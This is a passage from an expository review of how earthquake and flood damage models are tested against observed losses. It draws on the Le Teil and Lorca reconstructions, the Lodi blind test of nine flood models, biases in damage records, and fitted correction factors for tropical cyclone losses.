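A unit test examines one component alone. For example, the modellers checked that β, the spread of each fragility curve, lay between 0.3 and 0.8, and that the curves for light and heavy damage never crossed. They also averaged the vulnerability functions across each country and compared the averages with functions the US Geological Survey had derived from past earthquake losses. Economic losses agreed well for Italy and Greece. Predicted deaths were too low for Italy and slightly too high for Greece, so the modellers decided that the fatality model needed more work.

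Integration tests combine several components, usually to reconstruct real earthquakes. The broadest used ShakeMap estimates of shaking for more than 20 European earthquakes between 1980 and 2017. The predicted losses had little bias overall but a lot of scatter. Crowley and colleagues attribute the scatter to differences between the modelled and real buildings, biased damage reports and a lack of instruments near many of the earthquakes. If the scatter is similar to that in the earlier flood example, even a test with 20 events can reliably detect only biases of about 1.6-fold or more.

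System tests run the complete model. The modellers used them to measure the effect of treating all the buildings in an area as if they stood at one point. In Belarus, where the commercial and industrial data came in regions averaging 35,000 square kilometres, this overestimated the average annual loss by 70%. In one Turkish region with several towns, moving all the buildings to the most densely built spot changed the average annual loss by 270%. Both percentages are relative to results from the model's own finest grid, which has cells about 1 km across. The tests show that the loss calculation is sensitive to resolution, but they involve no observed losses.

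Acceptance tests, which decide whether a model is ready for release, were still being planned in April 2020. The modellers intended to hold a workshop with experienced risk modellers and to compare their results with other models, and they had collected the figures for the comparison. For Greece, a 2018 model from the Global Earthquake Model gave an average annual loss of 560 million dollars, and the United Nations' *Global Assessment Report* of 2015 gave 5.1 billion. For Italy the two figures were 3.6 billion and 9.8 billion. Because the Greek figures differ ninefold, a new model could agree with one of them and still be badly wrong.

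### Le Teil: choosing the earthquake

The most detailed reconstruction is of a small earthquake, of magnitude 4.9, that struck next to Le Teil, a town in the Rhône valley in southern France, on 11 November 2019. It was only about 1 km deep, so the shaking was violent close to the fault and faded quickly with distance. No instrument measured the shaking in the town, and the nearest one, 15 km away, recorded 0.045 g. Other researchers simulated the rupture and put the peak shaking directly above the fault at between 0.3 g and 1.9 g, with 68% confidence.

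*Comparing components for seismic risk modelling* (Trevlopoulos, Gehl and colleagues, 2024) begins with five published descriptions of the rupture. Their magnitudes are within 0.1 of each other, but their depths differ widely. The depth is 1 km in one description, 2 km in two, 10 km in another and 11.5 km in the last. The rupture is 10 to 25 km from the town's buildings in the two deep versions and less than 5 km away in the shallow ones.

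For each rupture, the researchers used the OpenQuake program to simulate 1,000 possible patterns of shaking at nine points in the town. They had no local measurements, so they used macroseismic intensity, a scale of how strongly an earthquake affected people and buildings in a place, to decide which rupture to keep. A field team had given Le Teil an intensity of 7.5.

To compare the simulations with that number, the researchers converted shaking to intensity with two equations, one fitted to Italian data and one meant for worldwide use. The Italian equation gave results closer to 7.5, while the global one gave lower, more scattered intensities. France's official shake-maps use the global equation, according to the researchers' *Response to reviewer comments*.

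This comparison of the two equations deserves little weight. With the parameters that Trevlopoulos and colleagues list for the global equation, the predicted intensity drops from 4.8 to 2.9 as the shaking rises past 0.04 g. Stronger shaking should not lower the intensity, so the list probably contains a mistake, which may explain the poor fit. Still, the shallow ruptures came closest to 7.5 with both equations, and the researchers kept the one at 1 km.

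A more basic difficulty is that the predicted damage was partly fitted to the observed damage. The field team worked out the intensity of 7.5 partly from the damage to buildings in Le Teil. The researchers then used this intensity to choose a rupture, which excluded ruptures that would have produced far too little damage, and used the chosen rupture to predict the damage there.

### Le Teil: what was the observed damage?

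Inspectors visited 501 buildings, and 327 of their forms had enough detail to use. The inspectors tagged buildings green, yellow or red to show whether people could safely use them, but fragility curves predict physical damage. Trevlopoulos and colleagues therefore wrote rules to convert the tags for walls, floors and other parts into the five grades of the European Macroseismic Scale, which run from slight damage (grade 1) to destruction (grade 5). This put 29% of inspected buildings in grade 1, only 7% in grade 2 and 40% in grade 3. The researchers suspect that their rules produced the dip at grade 2.

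A larger problem was that inspectors went only where owners had asked for them, and 82% of the town's 2,778 residential buildings were not inspected. The researchers made two estimates for the whole town. For the first, they assumed that 5% of the uninspected buildings were in grade 4 and another 5% in grade 5. For the second, they used the judgement of experts who had taken part in the survey to convert the colours into grades, and treated the inspected buildings as typical of the town.

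They compared these estimates with predictions from OpenQuake and from Armagedom, an older French program that starts from a map of intensities. The table gives the share of buildings in the two worst grades.

| Source | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Observed", with assumed damage to uninspected buildings | 7.0% | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| "Observed", with the experts' reading of the tags | 8.5% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
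| OpenQuake | 3.7% | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| Armagedom | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The data don't show whether OpenQuake predicted too much heavy damage or too little. Its 7.0% is below the estimated 12.6%, but about two-thirds of that estimate comes from the assumption about buildings that nobody inspected. If none of those buildings had reached grade 4 or 5, the total would be 4.4%, and OpenQuake's figure would be too high. The researchers also believe that inspectors skipped buildings that the earthquake had completely destroyed, which would raise the true figure. The data do count against Armagedom, whose 1.1% is well below even 4.4%.

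### Le Teil: swapping the components

The two programs used similar intensities and the same stock of buildings, so Trevlopoulos and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their results to how each converts shaking into damage. Some of the gap may also arise because OpenQuake averages over 1,000 patterns of shaking, while Armagedom uses a single map. As the example of the imaginary town showed, uncertainty about the shaking raises the average damage, especially severe damage, which needs unusually strong shaking. That might explain part of the difference between 3.3% and 0.0% in grade 5.

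Swapping the soil map had less effect than the researchers had expected. When they modelled the 327 inspected buildings one by one, the French map put 72% of them on fairly soft ground, which amplifies shaking, while the European map put 68% of them on rock. Yet in the runs for the whole town, the French map gave only slightly more damage.

They also swapped the exposure model. The French model has 2,778 residential buildings, 47% of them masonry, and the European one has 1,679, 71% of them masonry. Masonry is generally weaker than reinforced concrete, so the European model should put a larger share of buildings in the higher damage grades. In the journal article it does, but only slightly. The number of damaged buildings is nearly the same with both models because the European one applies its higher percentages to fewer buildings. A modeller who looked only at that number would miss the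 difference in the total number of buildings.

An earlier conference paper, *Can damage observations from the 2019 Le Teil (France) earthquake challenge ESHM20* (Trevlopoulos, Gehl and Negulescu, 2024), reported the opposite, that the French exposure model gave more heavy damage. The researchers suggested that the different masonry shares might explain this, but that does not make sense because the French model has less masonry.

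The conference paper also gave different predictions of heavy damage. It put 0.9% of buildings in the two worst grades with Armagedom and 1.2% with OpenQuake. Both figures were below the observed damage, and the researchers took their closeness as a sign that the two approaches gave similar results. In the journal article, the OpenQuake figure for the same earthquake and town is nearly six times higher, and the two approaches no longer agree. The researchers had changed the ground-motion model and the fragility curves they assigned to the buildings, and the choices in both papers were defensible. The difference between the two OpenQuake figures is a better guide to the method's uncertainty than the gap between any one run and the observations.

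### A referee's objection

*Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard and Risk Models* (Trevlopoulos, Gehl and colleagues, 2023), the version of the study first submitted to the journal, reported in its summary that some scenarios matched the observations. It attributed the major mismatches to factors outside the models, such as the location of the earthquake. A test that credits the models for matches but attributes mismatches to other factors cannot show that the models are wrong.

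In the *Review of Manuscript egusphere-2023-1740*, a referee objected to the word "testing" because "one earthquake cannot test or validate a probabilistic model, only its components." The referee added that the study contained no statistical tests and didn't use the European components in their original form. The ground-motion equation was a preliminary version, and the researchers had merged some building classes.

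The researchers accepted all of this in their response. They replaced "testing" with "comparison" or "evaluation", changed the title, and added runs with the proper European ground-motion equation and with the original building classes. Using the original classes made almost no difference to the results.

The referee was right about the full model, except that one event can refute a model in which it was impossible, as happened with Tohoku. The researchers averaged the predicted damage over all 1,000 simulations and compared this average with the observations. They could also have reported how much the damage varied between simulations, so that readers could see whether 12.6% was a surprising outcome. The Marmara study found that this variation can be large even when the model is right.

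Average damage may be especially misleading for moderate earthquakes. *Phase Transitions in Collective Damage of Civil Structures under Natural Hazards* (Oh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated earthquakes near 5,943 multistorey buildings in Milpitas, California. At magnitudes between about 5 and 6, most simulations left nearly all the buildings undamaged or nearly all of them damaged, so the average level of damage rarely occurred. When the simulated buildings were more varied, these two groups of results merged into one broad spread. Damage in a city with a mix of buildings would therefore not split so sharply between the two extremes, but it would still be hard to predict.

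They also found that common engineering simplifications changed the probability of exceeding a given loss by up to 50% in moderate earthquakes. These results come from a simulation, not a reconstruction, although data from the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan show the local clusters of damage that they describe. If real towns behave like this, losses from a single moderate earthquake could be far from the average prediction of a good model.

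### Lorca and the order of magnitude

In May 2011 a magnitude 5.1 earthquake hit Lorca, a city of almost 60,000 people in south-eastern Spain, killing nine people and leaving about 10,000 unable to return home. In *Comparing observed damages and losses with modelled ones using a probabilistic approach*, Salgado-Gálvez, Barbat and colleagues (2016) built a database of 17,064 buildings and compared the modelled damage with the city's inspections and with insured losses of about 490 million euros. The match was not exact, but they argued that such models only need to provide the order of magnitude of a loss.

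That standard is lenient. If it means within a factor of about three either way, any prediction between roughly 160 million and 1.5 billion euros would pass. That accuracy is enough for a government sizing an emergency fund, but not for an insurer setting premiums.

It may also be the strictest standard the data can support. The 490 million leaves out deductibles and any damage above the insured limits. For the model, Salgado-Gálvez and colleagues valued the city's buildings at about 7 billion euros. They assumed that older buildings cost more to repair, up to twice as much per square metre for those built before 1920. If old and new buildings are the same size on average, this assumption alone raises the total value by about 40%, and the predicted loss rises with it.

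The researchers also pointed out that they had to assign ages and structural types to individual buildings partly from citywide census figures, so the totals could be about right even if they were wrong about many individual buildings. A map of predicted damage to each building therefore looks more accurate than it is. The same applies to any reconstruction that starts from census data, including the one for Athens.

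### Components that no version contains

Swapping components can reveal an error only if at least one version of the component is better than the others. When every version leaves out the same cause of damage, all the combinations fail.

The best-known case is Christchurch, New Zealand, where shaking during the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011 turned wet, sandy soil under whole suburbs almost liquid, a process called liquefaction. Houses sank, tilted and cracked as the ground beneath them spread. The government later cleared roughly 8,000 residential properties, most of them on damaged land that was too costly to repair. A model that calculates damage only from how hard a building shakes cannot predict this, whichever ground-motion equation or fragility curves the modeller chooses. Changing the fragility curves to treat buildings as weaker, until the predicted total matched the observed damage,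 would make the model predict too much damage on dry or rocky ground.

A modeller can sometimes find a missing cause from where the errors occur. In Christchurch the errors would have clustered on soft ground near rivers, including places where the shaking was not the strongest. Crowley and colleagues looked for such a pattern in Italy, where a national database records damage building by building, by reconstructing six earthquake sequences with the European fragility curves. The predictions were very good for L'Aquila in 2009 and Emilia in 2012. For Irpinia in 1980 they were good for serious damage but too low for light damage. They were too low at every level of damage for Umbria-Marche in 1997, Pollino in 1998 and Molise in 2002.

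Their explanation is that damage accumulates. The model uses only the strongest shaking at each place during a sequence and assumes that every building was undamaged beforehand. Umbria-Marche and Molise each had two large earthquakes close together, so the second hit buildings already weakened by the first. L'Aquila had one main earthquake, and the two in Emilia were far enough apart to affect mostly different buildings. The explanation fits those four sequences well but fails for Pollino, which had only one main earthquake.

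The choice of towns may also account for some of the shortfall in predicted damage at Pollino. The modellers used only municipalities where inspectors had filled in forms for at least 80% of the buildings, since elsewhere they couldn't tell which buildings were undamaged. These tend to be the places that suffered most, so the selection favours towns where the shaking or the damage was worse than expected. Even a correct model would predict too little damage on average in such towns. However, the modellers selected towns the same way for L'Aquila and Emilia, where the predictions were good.

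### Choosing the winner afterwards

Reconstructions are good at showing which components matter. At Le Teil, rupture depth strongly affected the predicted shaking, but the soil map had little effect on the predicted damage. The source of the shaking mattered a lot in Thessaloniki and much less in Athens. Such results can guide spending on better data. They are also fairly safe from hindsight bias, because the size of the difference between two runs doesn't depend on which is closer to the observations.

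Concluding that the best-matching combination is the right one is much riskier. Trevlopoulos and colleagues compared nine combinations of shaking, soil and exposure for the whole town. Suppose each had a 20% chance of matching the observed damage by luck. If the nine were independent, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The combinations share most of their parts, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 20%. Researchers can also choose among ruptures, intensity equations and ways of converting inspection tags, and each choice adds another chance of a lucky match.

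Trevlopoulos and colleagues recommended the French exposure data and soil map, even though the runs with European exposure data agreed better overall with the observed damage. They chose the French inputs because these describe the town in finer detail and give soil conditions closer to what they expected there. Someone could have given these reasons before the earthquake, and they justify the choice better than a good fit to damage estimates that rest largely on judgement would.

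A stronger check is to apply the same combination, unchanged, to another earthquake. In the Italian sequences, for example, a team with only the data from L'Aquila and Emilia would have kept the European fragility curves, while a team with only the data from Molise would have concluded that Italian buildings were weaker than the curves implied.

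## A blind test of flood models, and what damage claims measure

Researchers who reconstruct a past disaster usually know the damage before they run the model. They also make many judgement calls, such as how to translate local building types into the model's categories and what to enter where data are missing. Suppose three of these choices each have a defensible alternative that raises the predicted loss by half. The defensible predictions then span a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. A modeller who knows the observed loss can end up close to it without being dishonest, by rechecking assumptions only when the prediction looks wrong.

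A blind test removes this opportunity. The modellers receive data on the hazard and the buildings, and must submit their predictions before they see the damage. Seismologists and hydrologists had already run such tests, but Molinari, Scorzini and colleagues believe that theirs, reported in *Are flood damage models converging to “reality”?* (2020), was the first for flood damage models.

### The Lodi flood

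Lodi, a town in northern Italy, flooded on 25 and 26 November 2002, when the river Adda overflowed after two weeks of heavy rain. According to a simulation of the flood, the water reached 877 buildings. The owners of 345 of them applied for public compensation, and in 2017 researchers at the Politecnico di Milano entered their paper forms into a database.

Eight research groups ran nine damage models on the 877 buildings. They all used the same simulated water depths, building records and prices, and predicted damage to the buildings but not their contents. Only the group that organised the test had the claims. A member of the team that managed the data also helped run the models, so the test may not have been blind for all nine models.

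Some of the models are empirical, fitted to damage from earlier floods. Others are synthetic, built from experts' estimates of what the water would damage and what the repairs would cost. The Italian model INSYDE, which is synthetic, simulates water rising step by step through a building. None of the nine models had been fitted to data from Lodi.

The claims totalled about 5.5 million euros (the article rounds this to 6 million). The table gives the results that Molinari and colleagues report. Most of the models are named after the place they come from.

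| Model | Basis | Prediction for 877 buildings (million euros) | Prediction for the 345 with claims (million euros) | Ratio to claims | Correlation with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | Expert judgement | 12 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Modena, several variables | Claims from a 2014 flood | 20 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| INSYDE (Italy) | Simulated flooding and repair costs | 21 | 9 | 1.7 | 0.18 |
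| CEPRI (France) | Expert estimates of repair work | 25 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.15 |
| Modena, depth only | Claims from a 2014 flood | 30 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| Dutch | Flood data, literature and judgement | 29 | 14 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| FLEMO-ps (Germany) | Interviews after floods in 2002 | 58 | 30 | 5.3 | 0.13 |
| Alpine | Damage from mountain floods | 102 | 50 | 9.0 | 0.15 |
| Japanese | Surveys since 1954 | 155 | 77 | 14.0 | 0.13 |

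For all 877 buildings, the highest predicted total was about 13 times the lowest. For a single building, the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of 28 on average. Every model predicted at least as much damage as was claimed for the 345 buildings, and the Japanese model predicted 14 times as much.

The four Italian models came within a factor of 2.2 of the total. This is some evidence that local models do better, although the French model did as well as INSYDE and better than one of the Modena models. The Florence model matched the total partly by luck, because its omissions offset predictions that were too high elsewhere. It assumes no damage in buildings without a basement where the water is less than 25 cm deep, so it predicted nothing for some buildings whose owners claimed a lot. It also leaves out clean-up costs, which the claims include.

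A much cruder calculation had a smaller error than eight of the nine models. The researchers multiplied the average share of value lost in severe German floods by the value of an average-sized home, and got 4.3 million euros for the 345 buildings, about 20% below the claims. They had deliberately assumed small homes, so the close result is partly luck too. Still, a detailed model should be able to beat such a calculation to justify its extra detail.

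### Where the spread came from

Because all the groups used the same water depths, the differences must come from exposure and vulnerability. The total value of the buildings ranged from 368 million to 889 million euros, mainly because some models count only the flooded floors and others the whole building.

The Dutch, Alpine and Japanese models all used the same exposed value of 889 million. They predicted that the flood would destroy about 3%, 11% and 17% of it, respectively, so their vulnerability functions alone account for a more than fivefold difference. The Alpine model is based on floods that carry a lot of sediment, which increases the damage. The Japanese result is harder to explain because little is known about the data behind the model, which had also performed badly in earlier Italian cases.

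An error in the shared water depths would push all nine predictions in the same direction. The simulated depths differed from the recorded ones by 0.2 to 0.4 m on average, and the mean depth at the buildings with claims was 0.86 m. In some of the models, damage rises with the square root of depth. Overestimating every depth by 35% would raise the predicted damage in those models by about 16%, which is far too little to explain most of the overestimates.

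### Right totals and wrong buildings

No model accurately predicted which buildings would have large claims. The highest correlation between a model's predictions and the claims was 0.26, so that model's predictions account for about 7% of the variation in claims. With 345 buildings, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of the differences between the models in the table's last column could be due to chance. Water depth, the main input to all nine models, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the claims.

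Arrighi, Ballio and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative analysis of flood damage models*, mapped the results. Where the water was about equally deep, the predicted damage varied smoothly from street to street, but very large and very small claims lay close together. The paper also gives the German model's total as 16 million euros, compared with 30 million in the other account of the same test.

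As at Lorca, a total can be about right even if the model is wrong about most buildings, because some errors cancel. In *Validation of flood risk models*, Molinari, De Bruijn and colleagues note that damage estimates are therefore more uncertain for small local floods than for floods that affect many buildings.

### What the owners claimed for

Because the correlations were poor, Molinari and colleagues examined the claims, starting with 44 buildings whose owners had each claimed less than 1,500 euros. These buildings were about the same size as the others and had been flooded almost as deeply, to 0.79 m on average. Nobody had issued an official flood warning, so residents had no time to put up barriers. Street photographs showed no steps or raised ground floors that could have kept the water out.

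The forms showed why some of the figures were low. About 12 of the 44 gave no details of the damage. Another 14 or so covered only a garage or boiler, whereas the models assume that people live in the flooded rooms. The remaining 18 were mostly for painting walls and replacing doors and windows, even in some buildings where the water had been about a metre deep.

These low claims are useful evidence, but they can't explain why the models predicted too much. The other 301 claims averaged about 18,000 euros. If the 44 owners had each claimed that much, the total would have risen by about 15%, and eight of the nine models would still have been too high.

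The researchers then compared 13 buildings that were similar in type, structure and condition, and in the depth and speed of the water, but whose owners had claimed very different amounts per square metre. Often one owner had claimed for new heating, wiring or plumbing and another had not. In other cases the cost of similar work, such as painting or replacing doors, differed by up to a factor of ten, perhaps because the official records were wrong about the quality of the fittings. The researchers picked these buildings because their claims differed, so the comparison does not show how common such differences are.

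They concluded that owners had claimed what they needed to make their homes usable again, given what they could afford, rather than the cost of repairing all the damage. Many also had little hope of compensation, because public money for private losses in Italy was limited, the criteria were strict, and owners had to prove their costs with invoices. Some preferred to pay for repairs off the books and not declare them.

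None of the low claims from buildings with more than 1.5 m of water mentioned damage to heating or plumbing, although water that deep should reach both. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because replacing a heating system would usually cost more than 1,500 euros, which would put the claim outside this group.

### Bad models or incomplete claims?

Suppose a flood does 30,000 euros of damage to a house, and the owner spends 12,000 on the most urgent repairs and claims only that amount. A model that predicts 30,000 is right about the damage, but its prediction is 2.5 times the claim. If most owners in Lodi behaved like this, some of the models may be better than they appear in the table. Alternatively, the models may have overestimated the physical damage.

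Incomplete claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also disagree with each other. INSYDE predicted 9 million euros of damage for the 345 buildings, and the Japanese model predicted 77 million. If the Japanese model were right, the owners would have claimed for only 7% of their damage, and INSYDE's prediction would be too low by a factor of more than eight.

Researchers fitted the two Modena models to 1,330 compensation claims from another Italian flood, around Modena. If owners in both places claimed in the same way, these models should already allow for incomplete claims, yet their predictions were 1.4 and 2.2 times too high. Either the owners around Modena claimed for more of their damage, or the models have another fault.

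Molinari and colleagues suggest that models from countries such as Germany overestimate damage in Lodi because people in those countries expect more compensation and declare more damage. This may be partly true, but the German model is based on telephone interviews, not claims. Schröter (2019), in *Improved flood risk assessment*, considers the answers in those interviews to be free of strategic bias. Compensation could still matter indirectly, since people who expect to be reimbursed may make fuller repairs.

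The models' predictions correlated well with each other, which led the researchers to ask whether claims and predicted damage are comparable. But all the models used the same depths and floor areas, so they would agree about which buildings suffered most even if those inputs were a poor guide to the damage.

Random variation in the claims also limits how well any model can predict them. Suppose that, over many pairs of equally damaged houses, the two owners' claims have a correlation of r. A model that predicted the damage perfectly would have a correlation of √r with the claims. If r were 0.2, that correlation would be 0.45. It would be as low as the Florence model's 0.26 only if r were about 0.07, in which case the claims would be a very poor measure of damage. Researchers could estimate r by matching all the similar buildings in Lodi, including those with similar claims.

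The best way to settle the question would be to send engineers to a random sample of buildings soon after they flood, to estimate the cost of repairing all the damage. The claims would be the main problem if these estimates were close to INSYDE's predictions and far above the claims, whereas the models would be the main problem if the estimates were close to the claims.

The sample should include buildings without claims. Lodi had 532 of these, and they accounted for about half of the damage the models predicted. Some may have stayed dry because they stood on slightly higher ground. If none of them were damaged, even the Florence model predicted more than twice the actual total, 12 million euros instead of 5.5 million. If they were damaged but their owners didn't file claims, the fair comparison uses only the other 345 buildings.

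The right quantity to predict also depends on the model's use. A government predicting how much compensation it will pay should test its model against claims, even if the claims are incomplete, while an engineer deciding whether a flood wall is worth building needs the full cost of the damage.

### Errors in other damage records

Insurance records leave out damage to uninsured property and the part of each loss that falls below the deductible. Suppose a storm does 2,000 euros of damage to each of 600 houses, 10,000 to each of 300 and 50,000 to each of 100. The total is 9.2 million euros. If half the houses in each group have insurance with a deductible of 5,000 euros, insurers pay 3 million. A weaker storm that did half as much damage to every house would cost 4.6 million, but insurers would pay only 1 million. Because payments fall by two-thirds when damage falls by half, no single multiplier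 can turn insured losses into total losses for both storms, and a model that predicts the damage correctly will seem to do worse in the weaker one.

Official damage totals can change for years. Molinari and colleagues report that the German government's estimate for the 2013 floods rose from 6.7 to 8.2 billion euros by 2016 (the article prints "million", clearly by mistake). A model that predicted 8 billion would have looked 19% too high at first and slightly too low three years later.

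Published figures also differ for older floods. Schröter puts German losses from the 2006 Elbe flood at 75 million euros, while *Regional and Temporal Transferability of Multivariable Flood Damage Models* (Wagenaar, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2018) puts them at 120 million. A prediction of 100 million would be 33% too high by the first figure and 17% too low by the second.

Interviews give more detail than official totals, but they rely on memory. In the German town of Eilenburg, researchers compared the water depths that residents had reported by telephone with water marks at 409 buildings. Schröter gives an average error of 0.37 m and a root mean square error of 0.76 m. Correcting for the average error would still leave a typical error of about 0.66 m for each building. Many people also can't give a usable figure for their loss. Of 2,098 interviews after three German floods, only 1,109 produced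 a figure for the share of the building's value lost.

Professional assessors avoid some of these problems. After the river Meuse flooded part of the Netherlands in 1993, insurance experts assessed the damage for a government compensation scheme. But the records for rented homes were incomplete, and analysts adjusted them by hand. Wagenaar and colleagues, who used this dataset, say that nobody now knows exactly what the adjustments were.

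Earthquake inspectors' colour tags are hard to convert into a measure of damage, as at Le Teil. Satellite images cover far more buildings, but they miss damage that isn't visible from above and can give a misleading damage rate if analysts leave out intact buildings. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact Modelling* (Anderson Loake, Patten and Steinsaltz, 2024) examined satellite assessments of 264,109 buildings in 26 earthquakes. In one area of Haiti that shook only moderately in October 2018, the assessment listed no unaffected buildings, but a separate map showed about 65,000 buildings that it had left out.

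Counting all the missing buildings as undamaged may understate the damage rate, because some may be missing only because clouds hid them. The assessment of the 2015 Nepal earthquake appeared to include both damaged and undamaged buildings, but when the researchers added missing buildings, the total roughly doubled. Counting all the added buildings as undamaged would cut the damage rate by about half. For the 2021 Haiti earthquake, a survey that used street-level images and door-to-door visits gave a very different damage rate from the satellite data. The satellites may have missed damage, or the surveyors may have gone mostly to damaged buildings.

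Anderson Loake and colleagues chose not to fit their model to the satellite data. They also measured how much published sources disagree about the same earthquake. On a logarithmic scale, reports of building damage differed about twelve times as much as reports of deaths. Reported deaths are therefore a more reliable test than reported building damage, but only for models that predict deaths.

### Do complex models travel better?

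The simplest flood models predict damage from water depth alone. Others add variables such as building type, water contamination and household precautions. These might help a model work in a new place, because a depth-only model contains hidden assumptions about everything it leaves out. But modellers also have to measure or guess each added variable there.

In *How useful are complex flood damage models?* (2014), Schröter, Kreibich and colleagues tested eight models that used between one and ten variables. They fitted the models to two-thirds of their interviews from the 2002 flood in the Elbe basin, then tested them on the remaining third, on the Danube flood of the same year, and on later floods in both basins. The errors were smallest for the data used for fitting and largest for the 2005 Danube flood, which was a different flood in a different region.

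The eight models performed almost equally well on the data they were fitted to, but their performance differed more on the new floods, where models with more variables tended to do better, reducing the average absolute error by up to 25%. No model was best in every test, and the smallest test had only 46 buildings. Even so, comparing the models only on the original data would have hidden most of the benefit of the extra variables.

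Wagenaar and colleagues tested how well flood models fitted to data from one country worked in another. Their German data came from interviews after six floods between 2002 and 2013, and their Dutch data came from one flood, on the Meuse in 1993. They fitted models to 350 records from one country, tested them on 200 records from each, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random samples. All the models used several variables. Some were Bayesian networks, which represent the links between variables as conditional probabilities, and others were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

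The German models predicted Dutch damage much better than the Dutch models predicted German damage. On some measures, a German model did slightly better in the Netherlands than the Dutch model did. The researchers attribute this to the variety of floods and buildings in the German data, which meant that most Dutch cases fell within its range. The Dutch models had to extrapolate to deeper water and more severe damage than their data included. Fitting the models to more records from the same country did not significantly improve their predictions, which suggests that the variety of floods matters more than the number of houses.

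The Dutch models' prediction intervals also did not show that the models were being used outside their range. In the Netherlands, the 90% intervals of the Dutch Bayesian network contained the observed damage almost 90% of the time. In Germany, the Dutch models' intervals were far too narrow and often missed the observed damage, so good coverage in one place does not guarantee good coverage elsewhere. The German models' intervals contained the damage about 80% of the time in both countries.

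Adding records from the country where a model would be used improved almost all the models, and the Dutch ones improved most. But the experiment involved only two countries, and the datasets differed in both variety and collection method, so it can't fully separate the two explanations.

At Lodi, extra variables gave no clear advantage. The Dutch model, which uses only depth and building value, came closer to the claims than the more complex German one. Molinari and colleagues attribute this to the available data, because the teams had to translate Italian building categories into foreign ones and fill gaps with assumptions. *Residential building and sub-building level flood damage analysis* reports that a random forest with several variables predicted damage better than single-variable curves, and that it was most precise when the researchers limited the set of variables. Extra variables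 are useful if people measure them the same way in the new place as in the place where the model was developed.

The choice of withheld cases also affects how difficult a test is. Anderson Loake and colleagues ranked 167 earthquakes by number of deaths and set aside every third one for testing. Their model predicted deaths in those earthquakes about as well as two leading systems did. But the training and test data could include earthquakes from the same countries, so this was an easier test than predicting deaths in a country absent from the training data.

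### Averaging several models

Modellers who can't tell which model suits a new place can run several and combine them into an ensemble. Figueiredo, Schröter and colleagues tried this with 20 models on floods in Germany in 2002 and Italy in 2010 (*Multi-model ensembles for assessment of flood losses and associated uncertainty*, 2018). They rated how well each model's properties suited each case, left out models that shared a dataset with a better candidate, and built many ensembles with different sizes and weights. They found that well-designed ensembles consistently gave more accurate estimates and reliable probability distributions. Molinari and colleagues cite the study as evidence that even a small ensemble does better than individual models.

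However, averaging failed at Lodi. The mean of the nine predictions for the buildings with claims was 24 million euros, more than four times the total claimed, and six of the nine models came closer. Averaging works when some models are too high and others too low, but at Lodi none was too low, so their errors could not cancel out. The two highest predictions pulled the mean up further. The median was 12 million euros, or 2.2 times the claims.

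Choosing the models by origin would have worked better. The four Italian models' predictions averaged about 1.6 times the claims, and the teams could have chosen these models before seeing any claims, because they came from the same country and the same kind of flood. The nine predictions ranged from 6 million to 77 million euros, with the claims at the very bottom, so the range would also have been a poor guide to the uncertainty.

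## Correction factors fitted to many past disasters

At Lodi, all nine flood models predicted at least as much damage as the owners claimed. A modeller could correct for this by dividing later predictions by some number, but one flood is a poor basis for choosing it. Records of dozens or hundreds of disasters allow a better estimate and also show how much the errors vary between disasters. If the errors vary a lot, a correction factor can make predictions right on average over the long run and still leave most of them badly wrong.

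### What a correction changes

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted loss by the same number. Mishra, Messori and colleagues (2026) do this for European windstorms in *Improving Europe-wide windstorm damage modeling using insurance loss data* by scaling the whole vulnerability function.

Changing a parameter inside the vulnerability function affects losses less evenly across levels of shaking. In the imaginary town, raising the median strength of the houses from 0.3 g to 0.6 g cuts the expected loss by a factor of more than 7 at 0.2 g, but only 2.7 at 0.4 g. Modellers can apply either kind of correction everywhere, or give each country or region its own value.

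Insurers base an allowance for omitted costs on a known gap in the model, not on a mismatch with past losses. Déroche notes that insurers who license a model without storm surge, the seawater a storm pushes ashore, may adjust its losses to include it. Another common allowance covers the rise in repair prices after a large disaster.

### A vulnerability function for tropical cyclones

The most thorough public example of fitted corrections comes from Eberenz, Lüthi and Bresch (2021), in *Regional tropical cyclone impact functions for globally consistent risk assessments*. They used CLIMADA, an open-source risk program, which divides the world into cells about 10 km across. For each storm, it estimates the strongest sustained wind in each cell and calculates the share of asset value lost there:

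f = v³ / (1 + v³), where v = max(V − 25.7, 0) / (V½ − 25.7)

Here V is the wind speed in metres per second. In the function, winds below 25.7 m/s do no damage, and V½ is the wind speed at which half the value is lost. The starting value of V½ was 74.7 m/s, which came from US building data that other researchers had checked against three American hurricanes. With this value, the function gives a loss of 11% at 50 m/s and 42% at 70 m/s. Raising V½ flattens the curve and lowers the predicted losses.

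The reported losses came from EM-DAT, an international disaster database, for the years 1980 to 2017. The researchers scaled each loss by the growth of the country's economy up to 2014, and counted a storm once for every country it hit. They matched 848 reported losses to storm tracks, but the model predicted no damage for 314 of them. They excluded these and another 61 events where the predicted and reported losses differed more than a thousandfold, which left 473 events in 53 countries.

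The 314 omitted events were the model's worst underpredictions, so leaving them out makes the model look more prone to overprediction than it was. The effect on total losses is limited, because the other 473 events account for 76% of all reported damage, but it is larger for any measure that counts every event equally. Damage reports also have their own biases, as the Lodi claims showed, and a fitted factor will reproduce those biases.

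### Two definitions of the best fit

Eberenz and colleagues fitted V½ in two ways. For the first, they chose the value that brings the total damage ratio to 1. Writing S for the simulated damage in an event and R for the reported damage:

Total damage ratio = (sum of all S) / (sum of all R)

For the second, they chose the value with the lowest root-mean-squared fraction, which measures the typical error for a single event:

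Root-mean-squared fraction = exp √(mean of (ln(S/R))²)

A value of 10 means that the prediction for a typical event is about ten times too high or too low. This measure weights every event equally, while a few very large losses can determine the total damage ratio.

The two criteria can require opposite corrections. Suppose a model predicts losses of 10, 100 and 1,000 for three events, and the actual losses are 30, 100 and 500. The predicted total is 1.76 times the actual total, so the predictions should be lowered to match it. But the geometric mean of the ratios of predicted to actual loss is 0.87, so the predictions are a little low on average in proportional terms and should be raised.

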